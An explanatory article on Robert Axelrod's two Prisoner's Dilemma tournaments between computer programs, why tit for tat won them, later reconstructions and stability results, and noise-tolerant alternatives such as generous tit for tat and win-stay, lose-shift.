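# Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments and the Success of Tit for Tat

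## How did tit for tat win the first tournament?

In 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two tournaments between computer programs. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly in pairs and collected points. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move, won both tournaments. It was submitted by Anatol Rapoport, a peace researcher at the University of Toronto, and was the simplest program in either tournament. Biologists, economists and students of international relations took up the result because it seemed to explain how self-interested parties can cooperate without an authority to enforce it.

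### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. Axelrod used these payoffs, with the first player's points given first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, 5), R (the reward for joint cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for joint defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. The definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that players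 cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as they can by cooperating. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns yields an average of 2.5 points a move, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

Playing the game repeatedly lets each player respond to the other's defections, which gives both a reason to cooperate, but in theory that reason disappears if they know which move is the last. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 200 times. On move 200 each does best to defect, because no later move can be affected. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do on move 199 will change move 200, and each does best to defect on move 199 too. The same reasoning applies to move 198 and to every move before it, so the players never cooperate. The argument is valid, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out, it requires each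 player to be certain that the other is rational, and to stay certain even after a long run of cooperation that a rational player would supposedly never have begun. In practice people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no announced end, except in the last few rounds.

If the players don't know when the game will end, the argument has no known last move to start from. Let *w* be the chance, after each move, that the same two players meet again. A point on the next move is then worth *w* points now, and one point on every move adds up to 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, or 1/(1 − *w*). Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects on every later move. Against this player, always cooperating is worth R/(1 − *w*), and always defecting is worth T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, cooperating is worth more whenever *w* is above one half.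 At *w* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14.

Against a partner who always defects, though, cooperation only loses points. Axelrod (1984) concluded in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that when *w* is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. A chess player can safely plan for the opponent's most damaging reply, but a player who assumes the worst in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will defect, and the other player will usually defect in return.

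### Fourteen entries and a coin-flipper

If a rule's value depends on its opponents, one way to compare rules is to have many of them play each other. Axelrod came to the problem through international politics. In *How to Promote Cooperation* (1992), he recalled that the game seemed to him to capture the tension behind the risk of nuclear war, and that he had been reading about computer chess tournaments. He invited game theorists to send in programs and received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. He presented his report, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), as a "primer" on how to play the game well.

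Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability, making 120 pairings. Each game lasted exactly 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the whole round robin five times to make the scores more stable, for 120,000 moves in all. He ranked the programs by their total points over fifteen games, and the entrants knew they had to maximise this total. In a 200-move game, two players who always cooperate score 600 points each, while two who always defect score 200 each.

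The entrants also knew that the games would last 200 moves, so the unravelling argument implied that they should defect throughout, but most did not. Eight of the fourteen programs were what Axelrod called nice, meaning that they were never the first to defect, or at least not before move 199. These eight took the top eight places, with averages from 472 points a game to tit for tat's 504. The best of the rest averaged 401.

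The gap arose because when two nice programs met, neither defected first, and both finished with about 600 points. Eight of the programs were nice, so each of them could count on roughly 600 points in eight of its fifteen games, including the one against its own twin. A program that defected first lost many of those points and in most cases never made them up.

### How one defection echoes

A program called JOSS shows why cooperation was so hard to restore. JOSS played tit for tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player cooperated. In a single exchange, defecting against a cooperating player earns 5 points instead of 3. Axelrod printed one of JOSS's games against tit for tat move by move, and the two programs' rules explain the whole game.

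Both programs cooperated for five moves. On move 6 JOSS made one of its random defections. Tit for tat copied it on move 7, while JOSS cooperated because tit for tat had cooperated on move 6. They continued copying each other's previous moves, so JOSS defected on even moves and tit for tat on odd ones. On move 25, when JOSS was due to cooperate, it randomly defected again. Both had now defected on the same move, and because each copied the other, neither rule could end the mutual defection, which lasted from move 25 to move 200.

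The scores add up as follows:

| Moves | What happened | Tit for tat | JOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperated | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | Alternating defections, ten by JOSS and nine by tit for tat | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defected | 176 | 176 |
| Total | | 236 | 241 |

JOSS finished 5 points ahead of its partner but 359 points below what it would have scored with steady cooperation. The first echo lowered scores only modestly, because alternating defections still average about 2.5 points a move, and most of the loss came after the second echo.

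Axelrod thought that many entrants recognized that a defection earns more immediately and that the other player might punish it, but tended to miss that their own program would then answer the punishment with another defection. JOSS was in effect punishing itself, because tit for tat repeated its defections back to it one move later. Tit for tat shares this fault. It forgives a defection after one reply, but it always replies, which is enough to keep a cycle of retaliation going against a partner that also retaliates.

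### The two programs that decided the order

The nice programs all scored about 600 against one another, so their ranking depended on their games against the other programs. Two of those, DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, accounted for most of the differences. Axelrod called them kingmakers because their games determined which program won, even though they finished tenth and ninth.

DOWNING kept running estimates of how likely the other player was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after DOWNING defected. It then chose the move with the better long-run return. If the two estimates were close, the other player seemed unresponsive, and defection was the better choice. If the other player answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, cooperation was the better choice. Both estimates began at one half, which amounts to assuming an unresponsive partner, so DOWNING opened every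 game with two defections.

Tit for tat lost very few points to these openings. It defected on moves 2 and 3, returned to cooperating once DOWNING did, and both programs cooperated for the remaining 197 moves and scored 597. The entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi also responded in a way that made cooperation look profitable, and scored 601. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. James Friedman's entry, for example, cooperated until the other player defected and never again, so DOWNING's opening led to nearly 200 moves of joint defection.

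GRAASKAMP played tit for tat for fifty moves, defected on move 51 as a probe, and then played tit for tat for five more moves. If the opponent's replies looked like those of tit for tat, GRAASKAMP cooperated from then on. Against most other programs, it kept defecting at irregular intervals. Tit for tat lost 3 points because of the probe and again scored 597. No other nice program scored more than 433 against GRAASKAMP.

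Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprinted the full table of scores, game by game. (The first author is the psychologist Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) Grouping its columns shows how much depended on the two kingmakers:

| Entry | Total against the eight nice entries | Against DOWNING | Against GRAASKAMP | Total against the other five | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
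| Tit for tat | 4,790 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 4,793 | 601 | 310 | 1,803 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 4,790 | 158 | 433 | 1,907 | 486 |
| Grofman | 4,789 | 309 | 376 | 1,763 | 482 |
| Shubik | 4,790 | 271 | 348 | 1,802 | 481 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 4,794 | 200 | 319 | 1,853 | 478 |
| Friedman | 4,790 | 207 | 307 | 1,798 | 473 |
| Davis | 4,790 | 194 | 307 | 1,786 | 472 |

Against the remaining five opponents, which included JOSS and RANDOM, tit for tat had the lowest total of the eight nice entries, and without the games against DOWNING and GRAASKAMP it would have dropped from first among them to last. It scored only 441 against RANDOM because it kept cooperating whenever RANDOM had happened to cooperate on the previous move, while Friedman's entry soon stopped cooperating and scored 598.

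Tit for tat's play against DOWNING is evidence that its victory was not an accident. It answered defection promptly and returned to cooperation just as promptly, which was the right way to handle DOWNING, and few of the experts had thought of it. The game with GRAASKAMP is weaker evidence because that program tested for tit for tat, already the best-known rule in the field. Yet that game was decisive, because tit for tat scored 287 more points against GRAASKAMP than the entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi did, and finished only about 60 points ahead of that entry overall.

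### Three programs that would have won

Axelrod found rules that would have done better than tit for tat against the same entrants. The most successful was DOWNING, changed only so that it began by assuming its partners were responsive. It would have averaged 542 points and won easily.

Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had sent this program to every prospective entrant as a sample submission, but nobody entered it. It would have gained points against JOSS, for example, by ignoring random defections. As long as these stay isolated, they start no echo of retaliation, and tit for two tats earns 3 points on nine moves out of ten, an average of 2.7 a move. Tit for tat averaged little more than 1 against JOSS. JOSS would earn more than tit for two tats, about 3.2 a move, but being outscored by an opponent carried no penalty.

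The third, LOOK AHEAD, would have averaged 520. It borrowed its method from chess programs and had won a preliminary tournament in which tit for tat came second. Entrants also received a description of that tournament, and many tried to improve on tit for tat, mostly by making it a little greedier or harsher. Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive for their own good, and that a rule in this field would have done best by being much more forgiving than tit for tat. He warned readers not to assume that an eye for an eye must be the best policy. On his reading, tit for tat was the best of the fourteen rules submitted, but the tournament did not show that it was the best possible rule even against those opponents.

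The payoffs may have mattered as well. Axelrod tried only one of the infinitely many sets of payoffs that make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rapoport and colleagues cite Kretz's 2011 simulations, in which different strategies won round robins under different payoffs. They conjectured that tit for tat might lose if each player got 1 point for joint cooperation and −1 for joint defection, while a lone defector got 200 and the partner got −200. They did not rerun Axelrod's field with these payoffs. A player would need 200 rounds of joint cooperation to make up for the points lost to one unanswered defection.

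### Changing the format and the test of success

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to test a different tournament format. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, had each group play a round robin, and sent the three winners to a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat reached the final most often, in 42.1% of cases, but won the competition in only 11.0%. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30.0%, and Rapoport's own entry with William Stein won 24.8%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%.

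Tit for tat kept losing finals because of the last few moves. The finalists were nearly always nice, so their scores against each other differed by only a handful of points, which came from the end of the game. The two most successful entries both defected on moves 199 and 200. Against tit for tat, each side earned 594 points from 198 moves of cooperation. The defector then earned 5 points and 1, while tit for tat earned 0 and 1, so the defector won 600 to 595. Against its own copy, each of the two entries scored 596. One final that Rapoport and colleagues describe put tit for tat and Nydegger's entry against Stein and Rapoport's. Counting the games with copies, tit for tat and Nydegger's entry each totaled 1,795, and Stein and Rapoport's totaled 1,796.

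Winning by one point because a program knows when the game will end is poor evidence that it deals better with other players. The exercise does show that tit for tat's first place depended on the tournament format. Tit for tat profited from the kingmakers in a large single round robin, but a final among nice programs excluded them.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of games they won. Tit for tat came last with no wins, because it can never outscore its partner. To do that, a player must defect alone more often than its partner does, and tit for tat defects only in reply to a defection. According to the score table, JOSS had the most wins, twelve, although it finished twelfth on points. (The paper's text credits the twelve wins to Scott Feld's entry, but the printed scores give that entry ten.) The rankings by wins and by points were unrelated, with a rank correlation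 of −0.10.

This is much less persuasive as a criticism of the tournament. Axelrod had told entrants to maximise points, as Rapoport and colleagues acknowledge, although they suspect from the program descriptions that many were trying to win individual games anyway. More importantly, in football and chess one side's gain is the other's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are supposed to represent everything a player cares about, so a player with 241 points and a win is worse off than one with 597 and a draw. Axelrod (2023) made the same point in *A Passion for Cooperation*, explaining that a rule cannot win a zero-sum tournament without winning a game, but that tit for tat did so here because it drew more cooperation out of its partners than any other entry.

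### Running the programs again

Nobody can repeat the first tournament exactly, because the original code is lost and only the published report survives, as Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The developers of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for such tournaments, have rebuilt the fifteen programs from Axelrod's descriptions, some of which are vague. For instance, one entry adjusted its probability of cooperating by a process that Axelrod called complex but did not explain.

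In these reconstructions, tit for tat usually does not win. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* gives three runs of the full tournament that differ only in their random numbers, and tit for tat came fourth, first and third. Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019) repeated the tournament 500 times. Bernard Grofman's entry came first and tit for tat eighth, with little separating the top eight. Errors in the reconstructions may explain some of this, and so may chance in the original tournament, since several programs made random moves and there were only five repetitions.

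Yet the same eight nice programs took the first eight places in every one of these runs, despite changes of format, new random numbers and imperfect copies of the programs. This 1980 finding is more robust than the order within the eight, which changes with almost any alteration to the setup.

Still, the field favoured nice programs. More than half the entries were nice, and many of their designers had started from tit for tat after reading about the preliminary tournament. Against a program that always defects, tit for tat would have scored 199 points to its opponent's 204, and no change to its rule could have raised its score by much. How often a player meets such opponents depends on the field, and Axelrod had drawn his from a small circle of specialists who knew the same literature. For the second tournament, he advertised in computer hobbyist magazines.

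## Does the second victory show that reciprocity is the best policy?

The advertisements helped bring in 62 programs from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics, economics and evolutionary biology. All had Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament, including its account of the strategies that would have beaten tit for tat. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit for tat nevertheless won again. Entrants were allowed to submit a program written by someone else, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat.

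RANDOM brought the field to 63 programs, and the payoffs stayed the same. The main change was that players no longer knew how long a game would last, so no program could plan a defection for the final move. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last (*w* = 0.99654), which gives a median game of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. The games averaged 151 moves, so two players who always cooperated averaged 453 points each per game, and two who always defected averaged 151.

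Tit for tat averaged 434.7 points a game. Danny Champion's entry came second with 433.9 and Otto Borufsen's third with 431.8, while the last-place program averaged 220.5. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice, including fourteen of the top fifteen but only one of the bottom fifteen.

### Programs that tested for weakness

The nice programs again scored the same against one another, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the other programs. Two programs that probed for weakness affected the ranking most. TESTER, by David Gladstein, defected on the first move. If the other player ever defected, TESTER cooperated once and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it cooperated on moves 2 and 3 and defected on every second move after that.

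Against TESTER, tit for tat scored only one point less than it would have through constant mutual cooperation. It scored 0 on the first move, 5 on the second when it retaliated against a cooperating TESTER, and 3 on every later move, for an average of 452 points. TESTER never defected twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliated and averaged about 227. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had entered tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament but finished 24th in the second. Two people submitted the improved version of DOWNING, and both copies did even worse, finishing in the bottom half. They calculated that they would score more by continuing to cooperate with a player who cooperated slightly more than half the time, so TESTER exploited them too.

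TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, waited longer before defecting. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two moves, then defected once without provocation, and defected more often if the other player did not retaliate. As long as it averaged at least 2.25 points a move, it never defected twice in a row or on more than a quarter of its moves.

Axelrod thought the entrants had drawn conflicting lessons from his first report. Some concluded that they should be nice and forgiving, while others expected forgiving opponents and set out to exploit them. The exploitative programs significantly lowered the scores of the forgiving ones but gained little, because other opponents punished them. Two exploitative programs, TRANQUILIZER and TESTER, finished 27th and 46th.

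Tit for two tats fell from a likely winner to 24th, which shows how much the best degree of forgiveness depends on the opponents. Axelrod therefore tested whether tit for tat's success depended on this particular field. He found that a program's scores against just five of the entries accounted for 96% of the variation in overall scores. He then recalculated the results six times, five times by giving one of those entries' influence five times its original weight, and once by doing the same for the part of the scores that the five did not explain. Tit for tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments. In the other it came second to an entry by Robert Leyland that had finished 49th in the real tournament.

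Knight and colleagues repeated the regression on their reconstruction of the tournament and found that the same five entries explained 95.7% of the variation. (They compare this with 97.9%, but Axelrod's 0.979 was a correlation, which corresponds to about 96% of the variation.) The test is good evidence that tit for tat's success did not depend on one lucky mixture of these programs, but it does not show how tit for tat would do against kinds of programs that nobody submitted.

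### Letting the successful rules multiply

Axelrod also asked what would happen if people dropped unsuccessful programs and copied successful ones. He started with equal numbers of every program and simulated a series of generations. Each program's share of the next generation was proportional to its current share multiplied by its average score against the current population. Axelrod called this an ecological simulation because it changed the proportions of existing programs without introducing new ones.

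By the fifth generation, the eleven lowest-ranked programs had fallen to half their original share. By the fiftieth, the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared. Tit for tat led throughout, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

Paul Harrington's entry, which finished eighth, was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice. It was a version of tit for tat that defected on move 37 and then defected more and more often, unless the other player retaliated at once. Against most of the other leading programs it scored less than the 453 points of steady cooperation, but it made up the difference against weaker programs, scoring more than 500 points against some of them. For about two hundred generations its share grew along with those of the successful nice programs. But the programs it exploited were scoring badly and dying out.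 As they disappeared its average fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct.

This is a stronger argument for niceness than the rankings alone, because it explains why exploitation can succeed at first and fail later. It gives much less support for retaliation. In a population containing only nice rules, every rule cooperates on every move and gets the same score, whether or not it would retaliate against a defection. Tit for tat would then have no advantage in the simulation over a rule that cooperates unconditionally.

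### Axelrod's advice

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four properties. It is nice, so it avoids starting trouble. It is retaliatory, which discourages the other player from continuing to defect. It is forgiving, which helps restore cooperation. It is also clear, so the other player can work out that cooperation is the best response.

His book turned these findings into four pieces of advice:

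- **Do not be envious.** When Axelrod had students play the game, he told them to collect as many points as they could and to ignore the other player's score. They compared scores anyway, and sooner or later someone defected to get ahead. He suggested that players ask instead whether another strategy would have earned more against the same partner.
- **Do not be the first to defect.** Axelrod made exceptions for relationships that are likely to end soon and for places where nobody will reciprocate.
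- **Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.** More than one defection in return for each defection risks escalation, and less than one risks exploitation. He thought that the right balance depended on which danger was greater, but that something close to one for one would work in many settings.
- **Do not be too clever.** Complicated programs often misread their opponents, and some behaved so unpredictably that they looked random, which gave others no reason to cooperate with them.

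The last piece of advice has the weakest support. Tit for tat was the shortest program in the tournament, but short programs did no better on average than long ones. Borufsen's third-placed entry was about fifteen times as long as tit for tat.

Clarity may also have helped tit for tat because everyone who entered knew about it and had good reason to write a program that got along with it, which would not be the case elsewhere. Axelrod acknowledged this, and said that tit for tat benefits from being hard to exploit only if others expect to meet it, can recognise it and can see that it is hard to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more broadly that Axelrod did not define the four properties precisely enough for anyone to prove that rules with them will succeed, or even to say exactly which rules have them.

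### When nobody gains by abandoning tit for tat

Axelrod's mathematical argument is more exact. He called a rule collectively stable if, when everyone uses it, no newcomer with a different rule can score more against it than it scores against itself. Whether tit for tat is collectively stable depends on *w*.

Checking every possible newcomer sounds hopeless, but tit for tat responds only to the previous move. At any point it is about to cooperate or about to defect, and the newcomer's best move is the same each time either situation recurs. That leaves three patterns to compare:

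| Newcomer's play against tit for tat | Total score | Score when *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − *w*) | 30 |
| Always defect | T + *w*P/(1 − *w*) | 14 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²) | 26.3 |

Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns what tit for tat earns against itself. A player who always defects earns the same against tit for tat as against a player who never forgives, so the threshold is again one half with the tournament's payoffs, or (T − R)/(T − P) in general.

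For the alternating player, the condition is R/(1 − *w*) ≥ (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²). Since 1 − *w*² equals (1 − *w*)(1 + *w*), this simplifies to R(1 + *w*) ≥ T + *w*S, or *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Tit for tat is therefore collectively stable if *w* is at least as large as both fractions, here 2/3. For a rule that never forgives, the threshold is only 1/2. Tit for tat has a higher threshold because it forgives, so a player who returns to cooperation can collect the temptation payoff again two moves after defecting.

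### How cooperation could start among defectors

Permanent defection is also collectively stable, whatever the value of *w*, because a lone cooperator only loses points. With *w* = 0.9, defectors earn 10 points from each relationship. A lone tit for tat player among them earns 0 on the first move and 1 on each later move, for a total of 9.

A small group can do better if its members sometimes meet one another, since two tit for tat players earn 30 points each. If a share *p* of their meetings is with other members of the group, their average is 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 when *p* is greater than 1/21. With the second tournament's continuation probability, the threshold falls to about 1/580.

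The group needs to be concentrated only at the beginning, because once tit for tat players make up more than 1/17 of the population, they outscore defectors even if everyone meets at random. Defectors cannot invade a population of tit for tat players in the same way. They earn 14 points from each tit for tat player and 10 from each other, while tit for tat players earn 30 from each other, so arriving as a group makes defectors worse off.

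Axelrod used this asymmetry to explain how cooperation could emerge among egoists and then persist. The calculation depends on newcomers meeting each other more often than they would by chance, and he suggested that kinship or living close together might cause this.

### What stability does not guarantee

Many rules besides tit for tat can sustain themselves. According to the folk theorem, if *w* is high enough, almost any pattern that gives both players more than joint defection can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. For instance, two players might cooperate on every tenth move and defect on the rest, with each threatening to defect forever if the other departs from the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some equilibrium exists for every possible frequency of joint cooperation. Proving that tit for tat is stable therefore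 does not distinguish it from these other rules or give any reason to expect that a population will come to adopt it.

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton also overstated tit for tat's stability. In an influential 1981 article in *Science*, they argued that it is evolutionarily stable if two individuals are sufficiently likely to meet again. An evolutionarily stable strategy, in Maynard Smith's sense, has to outperform any rare mutant, but tit for tat only ties with unconditional cooperators, since both cooperate on every move. Unconditional cooperators therefore have no disadvantage and can spread by chance. Under Axelrod and Hamilton's condition, tit for tat is only collectively stable, which means that no mutant does better. Biologists noticed the mistake fairly soon, according to *Game theory in biology*, a later review of the field.

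*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how such a tie can end cooperation. Unconditional cooperators drift into a population of tit for tat players, and once there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit, defectors can invade. With *w* = 0.9, a defector earns 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit for tat player, while everyone else earns 30. Defectors therefore earn more than the others once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population.

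Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that every deterministic rule, including tit for tat, is vulnerable to some mixture of invaders. When everyone follows the same deterministic rule, most sequences of moves never happen, so a mutant can respond differently to one of them without lowering its score. If a second mutant then produces that sequence, the first may gain an advantage from its different response.

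Suppose a few players in a tit for tat population use a suspicious version that defects on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat falls into alternating defections with them and earns 23.7 points when *w* = 0.9. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection, cooperates from then on and earns 27. The two strategies score the same in all their other games, so tit for two tats has the higher average and can spread.

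These results leave the 2/3 condition intact, because no single newcomer can outscore a population of tit for tat players. But they undermine the further conclusion that evolution will preserve such a population. García and van Veelen show that there is a path out of every equilibrium of the game, so they expect populations to move back and forth between cooperation and defection. They point out that such cycles had already appeared in one of Axelrod's own later simulations, which allowed mutation among rules that remembered three moves. Reciprocating rules were common, but cooperation sometimes collapsed before they recovered.

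Errors can restore evolutionary stability for some rules, because occasional mistakes eventually produce every sequence of moves, and a mutant's different response then starts to lower its score. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a rule is stable under these conditions if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit for tat does not meet this condition. If one of two tit for tat players defects by accident, the other earns 26.3 points by retaliating and starting a cycle of alternating defections, but 30 by ignoring the defection.

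### Running the second tournament 25,000 times

The second tournament is easier to check than the first because the Fortran code for its programs survives. Knight and colleagues changed the code only enough to run it on modern computers. Because some programs make random choices, the researchers repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times, using Axelrod's five game lengths.

Tit for tat had the highest average score, 2.88 points a move, and won 63.2% of the runs. Borufsen's entry (k42r in the code) averaged 2.86 and won 31.4%. Seven other programs won the rest. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner in 1980, but different random numbers would have produced another winner more than a third of the time. Borufsen's program mostly behaves like tit for tat, with added ways of escaping from alternating or mutual defection. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the other player seems random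 or very uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting.

Most of the original ranking held up, but Champion's entry fell from second to twelfth. The program counts how often its opponent has cooperated and tolerates most defections from opponents with a good record. Knight and colleagues found that it never reset this count between games, so earlier totals could carry over and make opponents look more cooperative than they were. They corrected the error for their runs. Nobody knows whether the error affected the 1980 result, because the final version of the tournament code is lost.

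In the reruns, the programs cooperated on an average of 75% of moves. Knight and colleagues attribute this high rate to the first tournament, which had led many entrants to write programs that resembled tit for tat or worked well with it. Tit for tat's second victory was therefore not independent of its first.

To see how much the result depended on who had entered, they added programs from a library of 209 later strategies. With one addition, tit for tat won in 85% of the possible fields. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 63%, which counts single tournaments, where luck can decide a close race. The 85% comes from scores averaged over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck. With two, three or four additions, tit for tat won in 72%, 61% and 75% of fields. It usually won as long as the original programs made up nearly all of its opponents.

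When all 209 strategies were added, bringing the field to 272, most of the leading places went to strategies that computers had trained by trying out many variants and keeping the successful ones. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and tit for tat finished below it. The leaders cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker programs. Knight and colleagues conclude that a strategy needs to be a little envious to succeed in such a field and that it may be clever, which contradicts two of Axelrod's four pieces of advice. They still recommend reciprocity, and niceness when games are long or free of errors.

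Harrington's entry also profited from weak opponents until the ecological simulation removed them. Knight and colleagues did not run a similar simulation on the 272 programs, so it is unclear how much of the leaders' advantage would last once the programs they exploit died out. The leaders have better prospects than Harrington's entry did because they already cooperate with one another.

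## What defeats tit for tat, and what replaces it?

In both of Axelrod's tournaments, every program made exactly the moves its rule specified and received an accurate record of the other program's moves. People and governments, however, sometimes make moves they didn't intend or misread what someone else has done. Game theorists call such errors noise, and even a small amount of it badly hurts tit for tat's performance.

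### One mistake, then another

Axelrod-Python's *Include noise* gives an example of two tit for tat players whose moves go wrong twice. C stands for cooperation, D for defection, and the mistakes are in bold:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Second player | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | **D** | D | D |

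After the mistake on move 4, the players take turns defecting, as tit for tat and JOSS did in the first tournament. On move 8 the second player should cooperate but defects by mistake, and from then on both defect. If the first player had cooperated by mistake on that move instead, both would have cooperated and the defections would have ended.

A long game therefore switches between steady cooperation, alternating defections and steady defection. A mistake during either steady state leads to alternation, and a mistake during alternation is equally likely to lead to steady cooperation or steady defection. Each spell lasts equally long on average, so the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player is the lone defector in half of the alternating moves, so all four outcomes are equally common. The average score is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or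 2.25 points a move, the same as for two players who choose at random.

The error rate does not affect this average. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat's performance collapses at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Rarer mistakes only delay the collapse. If 1% of moves go wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 moves on average. If 0.1% go wrong, most games of 151 moves contain no mistake. Axelrod wrote in 2012 that he wished he had seen this flaw earlier.

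Tit for tat does not always do badly in noisy tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1986 tournament run by Christian Donninger in which each move had a 10% chance of changing. Tit for tat finished sixth of 21, behind strategies including tit for two tats and two versions of DOWNING.

### Three ways to recover

Two tit for tat players need a second mistake to end the quarrel that the first one started. Two of the best-known alternatives restore cooperation within two moves. In this table, the first player's move comes first in each pair:

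| Rule both players use | Mistake | Next move | Second move after | Third move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Generous tit for tat instead forgives some defections at random. Suppose each player forgives a defection with probability 1/3. After a mistake, the other player retaliates with probability 2/3, the first player answers that retaliation with probability 2/3, and so on until one of them forgives. A mistake leads to two retaliations on average. If 1% of moves are mistakes, two such players average about 2.97 points a move.

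One in three is also the most that a player can safely forgive at the tournament's payoffs. Molander's limit on the forgiveness rate *g*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia gives it, is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The first expression determines whether a single defection pays. A defector gains T − R, or 2 points, and then loses R − S, or 3 points, on the next move unless the other player forgives. The expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which is at least 2 only if *g* is no more than 1/3. The second expression concerns steady defection, which earns 5*g* + (1 − *g*) points a move and beats steady cooperation only if *g* exceeds 1/2. (The encyclopedia puts the limit at 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula gives one third.)

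In 1992, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that generous tit for tat, rather than tit for tat, eventually prevails in a simulated population when errors occur, as Patrick Grim recounts. But the best amount of forgiveness varies with the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports simulations by Grim and two colleagues in which players met only their neighbours on a grid. A rule that forgave 10% of defections tended to take over when the simulations began with a hundred different rules, while one that forgave 60% often won when they began with eight.

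Under contrite tit for tat (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*), players accept punishment for their own mistakes. A player who defects by accident cooperates on the next two moves, even though the other player retaliates on the first of them. Players still retaliate against every unprovoked defection, so others cannot exploit the rule as they can an overly generous one. But contrition only works if players know they have made a mistake. If one player misreads cooperation as defection and retaliates, neither feels at fault, and a cycle of retaliation begins anyway.

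Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If two players using it are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated the evolution of mixed populations of probabilistic rules and found that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful. It corrects mistakes and also exploits unconditional cooperators, because it keeps defecting after one accidental defection goes unpunished. Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population playing tit for tat and open the way for defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift prevents this.

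But win-stay, lose-shift did poorly in 1995, when Wu and Axelrod added noise to the field from the second tournament. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against these programs, whose designers had not planned for noise. Contrite tit for tat was better still once the other players had adapted to the noise.

The difference in opponents probably explains the disagreement. Against a player who always defects, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates on every second move, so it averages half a point per move while the defector averages 3. A successful rule in an evolving population increasingly meets copies of itself, but in a tournament it plays every uncooperative program in the field.

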